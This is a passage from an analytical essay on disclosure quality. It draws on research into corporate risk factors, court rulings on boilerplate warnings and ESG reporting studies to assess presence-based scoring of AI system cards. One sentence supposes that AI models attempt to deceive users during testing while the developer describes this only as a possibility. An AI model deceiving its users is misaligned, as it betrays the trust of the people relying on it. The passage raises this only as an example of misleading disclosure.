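Grossman explains it with a seller of apples. A closed box could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can be vague about it but can't lie. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". A seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. They also conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to state the true one. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesperson who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them.

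If readers of a system card assumed the worst result consistent with each statement, they would take "the model scored below 60% on the virology test" to mean a score just under 60%. They would take "we found the risk acceptable" to mean the worst score that any developer could call acceptable. A developer with a better result would then publish it.

Unravelling requires that readers can easily check a seller's statements after the fact. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" could mean many things. Much of the language in safety disclosures is closer to the doctor's claim. Even a precise test score may be impossible for outsiders to check, because they may not have access to the questions or to the version of the model that the developer tested.

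Readers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. Readers of a system card often can't, a problem NTIA complained about with training data. A developer that gives no details may not have them, or may have a good reason to keep them secret. Once silence has innocent explanations, assuming the worst is no longer the only rational response.

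The assumption that disclosure is free matters just as much, and Grossman acknowledges that the result fails without it. Suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples up to 100, that buyers pay for the number they expect, and that a label costs the seller as much as 30 apples. A seller with 60 apples makes 60 − 30 = 30 by labelling the box. If everyone with fewer than 60 leaves the box blank, a blank box holds 30 on average and sells for 30, so this seller gains nothing from the label. Sellers with fewer apples would lose by labelling theirs. About 60% of boxes therefore stay blank, even though buyers are perfectly rational. Buyers' scepticism still lowers the price of a blank box from the overall average of 50 apples to 30.

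Readers also have limited time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one. To make the same correction, a reader of a 300-page system card would need to know roughly what the developer could have reported, and most readers outside the field don't.

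Finally, readers of safety disclosures don't all agree on which results are good, whereas everyone in the apple market agrees that more apples are better. A high score on a virology test may alarm a regulator and please a pharmaceutical company, so a developer that leaves the score out might be hiding danger from the regulator or weakness from the company.

A presence score can make it harder for readers to be sceptical of vague statements. Buyers can see when a box has no label, but someone who reads only that a developer earned 20 points out of 20 can't tell which statements were vague, and so can't give extra trust to the developers that published figures. In the earlier table, the 4 units of trust for a specific statement would fall to zero among readers who looked only at the ranking, and the developer would have even less reason to publish the details.

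## What accounting research found about generic risk factors

Companies listed in the United States have described their risks in annual reports for about two decades. Researchers have compared thousands of these descriptions with share prices, analysts' forecasts and court rulings, and this evidence can partly answer whether readers penalise vagueness.

### The rule and the complaint

Before the SEC's 2005 rule, only companies registering to sell shares to the public had to list risk factors. The rule requires companies to disclose "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky" in their annual and quarterly reports. They describe these factors in words and do not have to estimate how likely each one is or what it would cost. Hope and colleagues point out that this leaves companies a lot of discretion.

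Many companies wrote very little of substance about their risks. In 2016 the IRRC Institute, a nonprofit that funded research for investors, published a review of 50 large companies, the five biggest in each of ten industries. According to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, the most common risks were competition, global market conditions and regulation, and companies often discussed them in general terms. Specific information about how a risk had changed was usually limited to a few words or a sentence in a long generic section. The institute's director, Jon Lukomnik, complained that investors could not use the lists to tell which companies were riskier, or which risks on a list mattered most. Cybersecurity was an exception, because companies had responded to recent pressure from investors and policymakers by describing the extent and effects of the risk.

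Arikan (2021) notes in *The effect of boilerplate language on nonprofessional investors' judgments* that in 2009 Yahoo's annual report named Google, Microsoft, AOL and Facebook as its main competitors, while Google's referred to general-purpose search engines and social networking sites. Yahoo later became less specific too. Pressure from the SEC seems to have added more text than specific information. Hope and colleagues found that companies lengthened their risk factors between 2006 and 2011, but that the number of specific items grew more slowly than the text.

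In 2020, the SEC changed its rules to require companies to separate their general risk factors from the ones particular to them, and to add a two-page summary if the risk factor section runs to more than 15 pages. In *The impact of risk factor categorization and summary disclosures on investor risk perceptions*, Prieto (2021) set out to study the separation requirement.

Summarizing risk factors may not help investors much. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* describes an experiment in which 100 retail investors read a modified annual report. Adding a summary did not change how risky they thought the company was, but linking each risk to the related figures in the accounts made them see more risk. The links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors in a separate test, perhaps because professionals already make those connections. The retail investors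 seem to have had trouble working out what the risks meant for the company's finances.

### How investors responded to specific text

Hope and colleagues tested whether share prices moved more when companies published more specific risk factors. For each of their 14,865 annual reports, they looked at the three trading days around the filing date and calculated:

reaction = |actual return − expected return|

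The expected return is what a standard model predicts from movements in the wider market. If a company's shares fell 5% when the model predicted a 1% fall, the reaction was 4%, which was about average. The formula ignores direction because specific text about a risk could move the price either way, by revealing that the danger is larger than investors thought or by reassuring them.

More specific risk factors were associated with larger reactions, after adjusting for the length of the report, the number of risk-related words, the company's size, its recent earnings news and many other variables. But the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 8 basis points, or 0.08 percentage points, to the reaction. The published coefficient of 0.0267 implies that this increase was about 0.03 (0.0008/0.0267), or three more specific items per 100 words. The average section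 had only about five, so increasing specificity by more than half added only a fiftieth to the average reaction. Trading volume rose by about 2%, though the evidence for that was weaker.

One would expect a small effect, because companies announce their earnings before they file the annual report, and the report contains much besides risk factors. The effect was about as large as that of the number of risk-related words.

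Companies that write specific risk factors might be the ones whose shares move more at filing time anyway. To check this, Hope and colleagues tested whether each company's specificity in 2006 predicted reactions to the reports it had filed from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required risk factor sections. They found no relationship. A fixed difference between the companies is therefore unlikely to explain the link between specificity and share reactions, though a difference that appeared later could.

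Among the specific items studied, sums of money and dates had the strongest links with share prices, while the names of people, organisations and places had no statistically significant link. This matters for any score that rewards specificity, because adding names is the easiest way for a company to raise it.

### What analysts could predict

A bigger price move indicates that investors thought they had learned something, but they may have been wrong. Hope and colleagues came closer to testing this with forecasts from the bank Morgan Stanley. Since 2007, its analysts have had to give three forecasts of a company's share price a year ahead: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. The distance between the last two indicates how uncertain the analyst is:

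spread = (bull − bear) / base

Suppose a share costs $100 today, and an analyst gives a base case of $110, a bull case of $145 and a bear case of $76. The spread is 69/110, or 0.63, which was the average in the sample. If the share ends the year at $90, it has lost 10%. The base case implied a gain of 10%, so the forecast was off by 20 percentage points, which was also about average.

An analyst who understands a company's risks should forecast a wider range of prices for shares that will end up further from the base case. Hope and colleagues collected 627 sets of forecasts by hand, 260 for companies whose risk factors were in the most specific fifth of the sample and 367 for companies in the least specific fifth. The width of the range predicted the size of the forecast error only for the companies with specific risk factors.

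This is better evidence than the price reactions because it compares what readers believed with what happened. But it comes from one bank, and companies were not randomly assigned to write specific risk factors. Some businesses, such as a mine with one large customer, have risks that are easy to describe and forecast, and their analysts might have done just as well without the risk factors.

### Secrets worth keeping

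Hope and colleagues found that companies that spend heavily on research disclose less specific risk factors, possibly because they fear helping competitors. For example, a manufacturer that depends on one supplier for a new component can warn investors that it relies on "a limited number of suppliers" without revealing the supplier's name to rivals.

The link between specificity and share prices appeared only among companies that reported no research spending. One explanation is that secretive companies include only specific details that are of little use to competitors, and these are of little use to investors too. The evidence that the two groups differ is mixed, since the difference was statistically significant for trading volume but not for share prices. Research spending is also a rough measure of secrecy, because a company developing an unproven technology may have risks that it cannot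 yet describe with names and figures.

AI developers spend heavily on research, so these results suggest that their documents would contain generic passages even if nobody scored them. A rater who finds such a passage therefore cannot assume the developer wrote it to earn a point.

### What generic lists can still tell investors

Two earlier studies were more favourable to the lists. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words, and Kravet and Muslu (2013) counted sentences that expressed uncertainty. Hope and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding that disclosures differed between companies. Those with a lot of debt wrote more about debt, and those with low tax bills wrote more about tax.

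The amount of risk text also helped predict how a company's shares would trade. Campbell and colleagues found that companies that used more risk-related words later had more volatile share prices, even after adjusting for past volatility. Kravet and Muslu found that when a company added sentences about uncertainty, more people traded its shares around the filing date and its share price became more volatile afterwards. *Risk disclosures, international orientation, and share price informativeness* found that in China, the shares of companies with more risk disclosure moved less in step with the market, which suggests that investors had learned something about those particular companies.

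These findings are compatible with the complaint that risk factors are generic, because a generic risk factor can tell investors something and still be less useful than a specific one. Hope and colleagues reprint the risk factors of Tennant, which makes floor-cleaning machines, as an example of low specificity. Tennant warns that a stronger dollar generally hurts its results, because it makes much of what it sells in the United States. This tells an investor the direction of the risk but not its size. Williams Controls, their example of high specificity, adds that foreign sales were about 41% of its total in 2007 and that it made nearly all its sales in dollars. An investor can use these details to start working out the effect of a change in the exchange rate.

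Coverage and specificity may also reinforce each other. When Hope and colleagues repeated Campbell and colleagues' test of share prices, the number of risk-related words had a stronger effect at companies whose risk factors were more specific.

These studies are the best evidence in accounting that mentioning a risk is informative, but they give only limited support to presence scores. The information came from differences in how much companies chose to write about each risk. A presence indicator removes most of those differences, and a fixed list removes more. Investors can learn from which risks companies themselves decide are most significant, but a developer that covers a risk because it is on a rater's list has not revealed whether that risk worries it.

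The lists may also have lost value. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018) reported that share prices responded less to unexpected risk factors than they once had. This is consistent with companies having learned to list everything, although investors could have lost interest for other reasons.

### What judges accepted

If investors respond to specific text and analysts forecast better with it, companies need a reason to keep writing generic text. One reason is secrecy. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, a working paper by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, examines another possible reason, that the people who review risk factors may prefer generic text.

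Risk factors can help protect a company from shareholder lawsuits. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally cannot sue over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company accompanied it with "meaningful" warnings. Congress did not define the word, but the report accompanying the act stated that boilerplate would not be enough. If the judge accepts the warnings, the judge can dismiss the case before costly discovery, in which the company would have to hand over internal documents. In the working paper's data, the odds of dismissal were about 86% lower when the judge ruled the warnings inadequate.

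Cazier and colleagues read 409 rulings from lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2015. Judges accepted the warnings in 264 rulings and rejected them in 145. The table lists the judges' reasons, except a few miscellaneous ones. Some judges gave more than one reason.

| Ruling | Judge's reason | Times cited |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Warned of risks that could change the results | 94 |
| Adequate | Specific, detailed or tailored to the company | 57 |
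| Adequate | Included the risk that came about | 56 |
| Adequate | No clear explanation | 47 |
| Adequate | Long or numerous | 30 |
| Adequate | Similar to warnings that earlier courts had accepted | 13 |
| Inadequate | Left out an important risk | 51 |
| Inadequate | Left out facts, which made the warnings misleading | 46 |
| Inadequate | No warnings with the forecast | 35 |
| Inadequate | Too vague | 35 |
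| Inadequate | Presented something already happening as a risk | 20 |

Judges objected to omissions more often than to vagueness. Some treated length as a sign of quality. One dismissed a case against Motorola partly because the company's risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had approved, which gives other companies a good reason to copy that language.

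The working paper then examines 144 of the more recent lawsuits statistically, comparing each company's risk factors with those of its most similar competitor. Cazier and colleagues found that judges were 13.7 percentage points less likely to reject a company's warnings when those warnings ranked at the 75th percentile for lack of specificity rather than the 25th. Longer warnings were also less likely to be rejected, with a gap of 7.6 points between the same percentiles, although this result weakened after adjusting for the topics that the companies covered. Using the same stock phrases as the rest of the industry made no significant difference. So judges seem to have favoured broad language, whether or not the company had copied it.

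A warning about "competition" gives a retailer more legal protection than a warning about one named rival because it covers all the others too. But leaving out a name can also cause trouble, as it did for Wayfair. A careful lawyer can deal with both problems by naming the main rival and adding a general clause about everyone else, which gives investors the name they wanted and makes the list longer.

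Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that their results might arise because companies with more generic warnings had better warnings in some respect they did not measure. Their sample also includes only companies that shareholders had already sued, so it cannot show whether specific risk factors discourage lawsuits. By contrast, Nelson and Pritchard (2016), whose study Arikan summarises, found that when such warnings were voluntary, the companies most exposed to lawsuits used less boilerplate. Their finding may be the better comparison for system cards that no law requires.

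### What the regulator accepted

The SEC reviews every listed company's filings at least once every three years and writes to companies when it finds a problem. Cazier and colleagues examined 33,725 annual filings, about 5% of which led to a letter about risk factors. Companies whose wording was closer to the rest of their industry's were modestly less likely to receive one. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity lowered the chance by about half a percentage point. Length made no significant difference, and neither did specificity once the analysis included all three features and the topics covered.

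Phrases common in a company's own industry helped it avoid a letter, but phrases common across all industries did not. This is probably because each SEC office reviews companies in particular industries, so its staff come to see the usual wording there as normal and notice when a company departs from it.

When the SEC did write to companies, it usually asked them to disclose more. In a random sample of 200 letters, the most common request was for greater specificity, made 84 times. The staff asked companies to add a risk factor 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. The law firm Mayer Brown (2018) concluded that regulators who want companies to write differently will have to make their responses match their guidance.

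Companies can also study what reviewers accept. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters, which it uses to help clients draft disclosures and to estimate how likely each client is to receive a letter.

### How far the parallel with presence scoring goes

Judges and SEC staff can reject generic text, and their official guidance encourages them to, but generic text still did slightly better with them than specific text. A rater who uses presence indicators cannot reject it, so generic text might do even better with that rater.

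But judges reward coverage for a different reason. A company lists as many risks as it can because it doesn't know which one will lead to a lawsuit. A developer that has seen a rater's list knows which items earn points and can cover each in a single sentence, so presence scoring need not produce documents as long as those written for fear of lawsuits.

Companies also have more at stake in court than on a transparency index. Adequate warnings can end a lawsuit that might cost a company millions of dollars, while an extra point on an index brings some good publicity. The court rulings therefore make it plausible that developers would write for an assessor who rewards coverage, but they do not show that a score gives developers enough reason to do so.

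One fault in the table would not show up in measures of coverage or specificity. In 20 cases, judges objected that a company had described something as a possibility when it was already happening. An AI developer could similarly write that its models "may attempt to deceive their users" after seeing them do it in testing. The developer would earn the point for mentioning deception, and only someone who knew the test results could tell that the sentence was misleading.

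### Detail about dangers and detail about remedies

Experiments can show how readers respond when only the wording changes. In *Fruitless effort?*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 96 business students in China information about an invented food company and asked them how attractive it was as an investment. Everyone read the same risks, but one group read nothing about how the company managed them, another read a generic plan, and a third read a specific one. In the generic plan, the company said it was "optimizing its food safety testing methods". In the specific plan, it added that it had inspected more than 1,400 batches in 2021 and that all had passed.

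On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 5.06 with no plan, 5.31 with the generic plan and 6.27 with the specific one. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. So the readers gave the company almost no credit for the generic plan, which would have earned a full point from a rater checking whether the company had a plan.

The specific plan was also much longer, so Miao and colleagues ran a second experiment with 43 students and plans of similar length. The specific plan averaged 7.29. The generic plan averaged 5.10 as a numbered list and 5.00 as plain text. Of the 14 students who read the plain-text version, only 7 answered correctly when asked whether the material had included any plans for managing risk.

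These groups were small, but the results support the idea that readers reward specificity when they read the document themselves. It is less clear that they should. Miao and colleagues argue that the specific plan worked because readers found it easier to imagine the company carrying it out. An inspection record with no failures is a good reason to trust a food company if the inspections were rigorous, but readers would find lax inspections just as easy to imagine.

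Experiments on the risks themselves have found the opposite effect. Arikan asked 170 people recruited online about an invented travel agency that faced strong competition. Some read a warning that named two competitors and said one had started advertising on television. Others read a more general version. Among people who had first read a news article about competition in the industry, the specific warning lowered average willingness to invest from 4.55 to 3.24 on an 11-point scale. The specific warning made no difference among those who had not read the article.

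In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, Yoo and Tan (2025) found that specific text about a risk's possible causes made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty seemed knowable. Specific text about the consequences made them less willing.

So specific text can reassure readers or alarm them, depending on its subject. According to Miao and colleagues, the SEC does not allow companies to describe their plans for managing risks alongside the risk factors, because readers might then take the risks less seriously. China's regulator requires companies to put the two together. An experiment by Demek suggests that the SEC's concern is reasonable. Investors read about two companies that oversaw their risks in the same way, but they thought a board was more effective when the company described its oversight in more detail.

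None of these experiments can fully separate how much specific text informs readers from how much it reassures them, because the companies were invented and had no true level of risk to judge against. A researcher could test this by giving readers descriptions of real safeguards, some of which later failed, and seeing whether specific text helped them identify the failures. The Morgan Stanley forecasts come closest to such a test, and in them specific text was associated with better judgment. But those readers follow companies for a living, and a policymaker with an afternoon to read a system card may be more like the business students.

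These results suggest that an AI developer can look safer by being specific about safeguards and vague about dangers. A specificity score would not discourage this, because it counts a figure about a safeguard the same as a figure about a failed test.

Arikan's experiment also shows that vague warnings can backfire. After answering the first questions, participants read that the travel agency had lost much of its market share to competitors. Those who had read the general warning were more surprised, and their rating of the managers' credibility fell by 0.78 points, compared with 0.26 among those who had read the specific one. This gives companies a reason to be candid about risks that are likely to materialize soon, but an AI developer has much less reason to be candid about a catastrophe that may never happen, or that would be so severe that the developer's reputation would hardly matter.

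## What sustainability research found about the amount and the quality of disclosure

Many companies publish environmental, social and governance (ESG) information, which covers their environmental impact, how they treat workers and other people, and how they govern themselves. Most of this reporting began voluntarily, but many governments now require some of it.

Researchers often judged the quality of sustainability reports by how much they contained, because pages and topics are easy to count. According to *Does Designing Environmental Sustainability Disclosure Quality Measures make a difference?* (Helfaya and Whittington, 2018), about 80% of research on corporate environmental reporting measured quality along only one or two dimensions. Using amount to measure quality works if companies that disclose more also disclose better information. Later studies measured amount and quality separately,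 and their results differ on how closely the two are related.

### Twenty years of annual reports

The largest study, *Global Evolution of Environmental and Social Disclosure in Annual Reports* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2024), covers over 210,000 annual reports published by 24,271 public companies in 30 countries and regions between 2001 and 2020.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Environmental and Social Disclosure Has Evolved Around the World* (2023) describes how researchers used a dictionary of terms to measure disclosure. They took words on seven topics, such as climate change and human capital, from voluntary reporting frameworks and used software to add words and phrases with similar meanings. To measure the amount of disclosure, they counted the words in sentences containing a dictionary term. For quality, they measured boilerplate, specificity, similarity to the previous year's text and the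 number of infographics.

The amount of disclosure grew more than sixfold, and by 2020 the median company wrote over 1,700 words on these subjects. Boilerplate rose from 3.6% to over 12.5%, and specificity fell slightly. In an article for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, Lin and colleagues wrote that boilerplate made up most of the increase.

Their percentages, however, suggest that boilerplate accounts for only a small part of the growth. If a company's text grew from 280 words to 1,700, and its boilerplate sentences were of average length, boilerplate would have grown from about 10 words (3.6% of 280) to about 210 (12.5% of 1,700). That increase of about 200 words is 14% of the 1,420 words added. Some of the other 86% may also be vague without counting as boilerplate.

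A text that becomes six times as long and only slightly less specific contains perhaps five times as many names, dates and figures as before. An analyst looking for an emissions figure therefore probably has a better chance of finding it in the 2020 report than in the 2001 one, though someone who reads the whole report learns less per page.

### Voluntary frameworks and legal mandates

Over the same period, the share of companies using a voluntary framework rose from zero to more than 20%. A framework such as the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) sets out what a sustainability report should cover. After adopting one, companies wrote more, used less generic language and included more infographics.

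Legal mandates had less encouraging results. Of the 30 countries, 23 introduced at least one during the period. Lin and colleagues looked separately at each country's first mandate and its most comprehensive one. Companies wrote more after the most comprehensive mandate but not after the first. Their text became more generic after both, and it also became less specific after the most comprehensive one.

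Companies choose whether to adopt a voluntary framework, and as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the adopters may be companies that already wanted to report better. A company that hires its first sustainability team might adopt the GRI and improve its reports in the same year, even if the GRI had no effect. This makes it hard to conclude that voluntary frameworks improve reports and mandates make them worse.

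Self-selection is less of a problem in studies of mandatory disclosure, because companies can't choose whether a mandate applies to them. But a mandate also brings in companies that would otherwise have disclosed nothing. If they write the minimum, average quality falls even if no other company's report gets worse. Governments may also introduce mandates when reporting is already changing.

One of the quality measures is ambiguous too. Companies that adopted frameworks repeated more of their text from year to year. Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign of consistency, but they also suggest that companies under mandates may be "recycling old content". As with Brown and Tucker's similarity measure, the right interpretation depends on whether the company's circumstances changed.

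A more recent study, described in Kim (2026), *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, gives a better idea of how much self-selection matters. The research team used language models to analyse more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. Among other things, the team measured "fluff", or promotional language, such as "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry", an example given by the sustainability news site Trellis.

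Reports became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, even though they contained more tables and figures. Thin reports from companies new to reporting explain part of this change, but companies that had been reporting since 2015 or earlier also became less specific and less quantitative.

Kim's team then compared companies that had adopted a framework with companies that had not yet done so. Adopting the GRI was associated with more tables but a lower density of quantitative information. Adopting the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board was associated with less fluff but also less quantitative text. Companies that adopted the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) wrote less fluff and disclosed more bad news. The team found no consistent evidence that frameworks improve reports, and could not rule out self-selection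 even in this comparison. Lin and colleagues' favorable finding about voluntary frameworks therefore looks fragile, although they studied annual reports from many countries and Kim's team studied US companies' sustainability disclosures.

Experience with reporting didn't help much either. Companies that had been reporting longer wrote more concrete reports, but mostly because the companies that started early were different from the rest. When Kim's team followed individual companies over time, it found only small improvements, mainly in the first few years.

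According to Kim, companies quickly did what anyone could check with a yes or no, such as publishing a report and naming a framework, because silence on these was conspicuous and hurt their reputations. They made much less progress toward specific, quantitative and candid reports, where people disagree about what good disclosure looks like. This pattern would be expected if companies were writing for a presence score, but the study did not test the effect of a score, and pressure from investors or campaigners could also have produced it.

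### Seven rankings of the same reports

Helfaya and Whittington tested whether the choice of measure matters by applying seven measures to the same set of 2010–11 reports. The reports came from 74 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market. The table shows what each measure rewards and where two of the companies ranked.

| Measure | What it rewards | GlaxoSmithKline | Scottish & Southern Energy |
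|---|---|---|---|
| Relative quantity | Environmental pages as a share of the whole report | 68th | 9th |
| Standardised quantity | Number of environmental pages, compared with other companies | 4th | 10th |
| Scope | Share of 32 topics that the report mentions | 6th | 48th |
| Average depth | Average mark, up to 3, on the topics mentioned | 1st | 49th |
| Weighted coverage | Marks from 0 to 4 on every topic, with 0 for a missing one | 5th | 50th |
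| Total quality index | Pages, range of topics and depth | 3rd | 14th |
| Multi-dimensional model | Content, credibility and presentation | 15th | 56th |

GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company, wrote many pages about the environment, but these were a small share of its report. Scottish & Southern Energy wrote nearly as much as the leading companies but covered fewer topics than most. It also scored zero for credibility, which in the multi-dimensional model depends on following recognised reporting guidelines and having an outside party check the report. Helfaya and Whittington based this model's weights on a survey of 86 people who prepare corporate reports and 177 who use them, and they consider it the best of the seven models.

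These two companies are not freak cases. For more than half of the 74, the best and worst ranks were over 30 places apart.

Two of the measures, scope and weighted coverage, nevertheless agreed almost perfectly. Their correlation was 0.992, and no company's rank differed by more than 12 places. Scope is a presence score that gives one point for each topic mentioned. Weighted coverage gives one point for a general remark, two for a detailed description, three for a figure and four for a comparison with a benchmark. This result seems to support presence scoring, because checking whether each topic was mentioned produced nearly the same ranking as grading each topic for depth.

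The averages show why the two agreed. The measures are related by a simple formula:

weighted coverage = scope × (average mark / 4)

The average mark covers only the topics that the company mentioned. The typical company scored 0.71 for scope and 0.70 for weighted coverage, which implies an average mark of about 3.9 out of 4 (4 × 0.70/0.71). Companies therefore got close to full marks on almost every topic they mentioned. When depth hardly varies, weighted coverage is the presence score multiplied by a constant, so the rankings have to match.

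Large British companies may have written about nearly every topic in depth, or the marking may have been generous, since one researcher did all of it. Either way, the sample contained hardly any empty mentions, so it can't show how well a presence score works when there are many. For example, suppose two companies each mention 24 of the 32 topics, one with an average mark of 4 and the other with an average of 1. Both score 0.75 for scope, but weighted coverage is 0.75 for the first and 0.19 for the second.

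The average-depth measure has the opposite weakness, because it ignores missing topics. A company that gives figures on five topics and omits the other 27 scores a perfect 3. One that gives figures on 28 topics and makes general remarks about the other four scores (28 × 3 + 4 × 1)/32 = 2.75. The second company tells its readers far more, and it could raise its score to 3 by deleting the four weak passages.

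### When the amount is a fair guide

The best-known evidence in favour of quantity comes from *ESG Performance and Disclosure* (Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl, 2019), which studied large companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Switzerland, Japan and Australia from 2015 to 2018. It measured the extent of disclosure with a score from the data company Bloomberg. The score runs from 0.1 to 100 and rises as a company publishes more of the data points that Bloomberg collects. For quality, the study used a ranking by the rating agency Sustainalytics.

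The two were strongly related in every country, but the link tended to be weaker where disclosure rules or investors' expectations were stricter. The coefficient was 1.3 in the United States, which required little ESG disclosure, 1.1 in the United Kingdom and 0.8 in France. Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues suggest that when disclosure is voluntary, companies with good results are more likely to publish them. Investors can then learn something about a company from how much it discloses, but they learn less when every company has to publish.

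"Quality" here, though, refers to the Sustainalytics ranking, which rates how well a company handles ESG issues compared with others in its industry, not how specific or informative its reports are. The ranking also takes disclosure into account, so part of the relationship results from how the ranking is calculated.

The Bloomberg score also differs from a word count or a loosely worded checklist because it depends on published data. So the result mainly supports presence indicators that a company can meet only by disclosing a fact.

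The amount of disclosure is a fair guide when companies can't write more without adding information, or when companies with poor results prefer to say nothing. It becomes a poor guide when saying nothing is embarrassing and filler is easy to write. A company that discussed its carbon emissions at length in 2001 had probably taken the trouble to measure them. By 2020 carbon was a standard topic, and discussing it no longer set a company apart.

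Companies can still come to report more figures under these conditions if people agree on what to measure. LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026) describes an analysis of 2.9 million sustainability indicators from ten years of European companies' reports. Companies increasingly disclosed data on their carbon performance, but their coverage of social issues and of the value chain, including suppliers, remained patchy.

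Companies can improve the quality of their reporting without behaving better. *Corporate ESG reporting quantity, quality and performance* (Arvidsson and Dumay, 2022) found that the quality of ESG information from Swedish multinationals improved steadily, while their ESG performance levelled off around 2015.

### Why more disclosure went with more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, though one might expect the opposite. They compared ESG ratings from three agencies for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of a company's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 12.3, about the same as for ratings of 40, 52 and 64. When a company's Bloomberg disclosure score rose by 15 points (one standard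 deviation), disagreement rose by 1.4, or roughly a ninth of the average.

Their explanation is that when a company says nothing about a topic, raters tend to assume the worst if the topic is important in the company's industry, and average performance if few companies in the industry report on it. Raters who follow these rules of thumb arrive at similar scores. Once the company publishes its rate of workplace injuries, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good. If the company also publishes deaths and lost working days, raters may choose different figures or weight them differently.

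The software company Workday, for example, adopted new GRI guidelines for its 2015 report, which grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it, and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

The link was strongest for environmental and social disclosures. Governance disclosures made little difference, probably because investors had already spent decades working out what good governance looks like. Christensen and colleagues also found that disagreement rose after countries made ESG disclosure mandatory, which makes it less likely that a hidden difference between companies explains the result. They advise caution about this test because most of the data came from a few countries.

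Other researchers found that disclosure can reduce disagreement among raters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) describes a study in which raters disagreed less about US companies that voluntarily published ESG reports. Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues concluded in a later review, *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, that the effect depends on the disclosure's characteristics and the institutions around it. A shared reporting framework may help. Cheng, Lou and Yang, in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, found that raters disagreed more when companies' reports were less alike, and that reports were more alike when companies used the same framework.

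Disagreement among raters is therefore a poor sign that a disclosure has failed. If a company discloses nothing and raters all assume the worst, they agree only because they lack information about it.

### Cheap talk about the climate

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it costs nothing and commits the speaker to nothing. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, looked for it in 14,584 annual reports from large companies around the world, covering 2010 to 2020. They trained a language model called ClimateBERT to find climate commitments and sort them into specific and non-specific ones, and then calculated:

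cheap talk index = (non-specific climate commitments) / (all climate commitments)

Suppose a report contains five commitments. One is to cut emissions by 30% by 2030, and the other four are vague promises, such as working towards a greener future. The index is 4/5, or 0.8. A company can't lower it by adding names and dates to passages about something else, though doing so would raise a specificity score for the whole report. Bingler and colleagues chose a language model over a list of keywords partly because companies had begun to adjust their wording to suit algorithms.

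They then examined three climate initiatives. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD engaged in more cheap talk, scoring about 4 percentage points higher on the index than comparable companies. Companies that had announced an externally verified emissions target did not differ from the rest. The index was about 4 points lower among companies that Climate Action 100+, a group of large investors, had singled out for direct pressure.

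The TCFD result does not necessarily contradict Kim's finding that adopters wrote less fluff, because Bingler and colleagues recorded whether a company had publicly supported the recommendations, while Kim's team recorded whether its reports adopted them. Supporting a framework takes much less work than using it, and a presence indicator that records only whether a developer supports a standard would not show whether the developer follows it.

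The Climate Action 100+ result suggests that companies write more carefully for readers who ask follow-up questions. But the investors chose which companies to target, so those companies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

From 2017 to 2020, total emissions grew more at companies that scored higher on the cheap talk index. There was no such link over the full period from 2010 to 2020, so the evidence for a connection is suggestive at best.

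### From companies' emissions to AI models

The distinction between coverage and depth applies to system cards with little change, as does Kim's observation that yes-or-no practices spread faster than good content. The statistical methods are harder to transfer because Lin and colleagues could average over thousands of companies. Only a few developers publish system cards, so a change at one of them, such as hiring a new editor, might move the average for the whole field.

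Having few developers also helps, because people can read everything. With ten developers and a list of 20 items, a rater would have 200 passages to grade for depth, which is perhaps a few days' work. The rater could then compare the depth scores with the presence scores, as Helfaya and Whittington did. If the two rankings matched, and the depth scores really varied, scoring presence alone would be good enough for that year.

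A disclosure that is good enough one year might not be good enough the next, because AI tests change quickly. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in 2026 as it was in 2016, so readers can compare a company's emissions over time. An AI developer has good reason to drop a test once its models get nearly every question right, but results from the new test may not be comparable with the old ones.

AI developers also lack common units. Sustainability has some, but its raters still disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* and attributed 56% of the divergence between them to measurement, meaning that the agencies assessed the same attribute in different ways. In AI, SecureBio reports the percentage of virology questions that a model answers correctly, while Anthropic has reported how many working days a team would have needed to match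 its results without a model, and nobody knows how to convert one measure into the other.

If developers publish more figures like these, experts may well disagree more about which models are dangerous, at least until they settle on what to measure. That disagreement should not lead regulators to prefer vaguer documents, because experts can examine and dispute a figure.

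## A presence index at work: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

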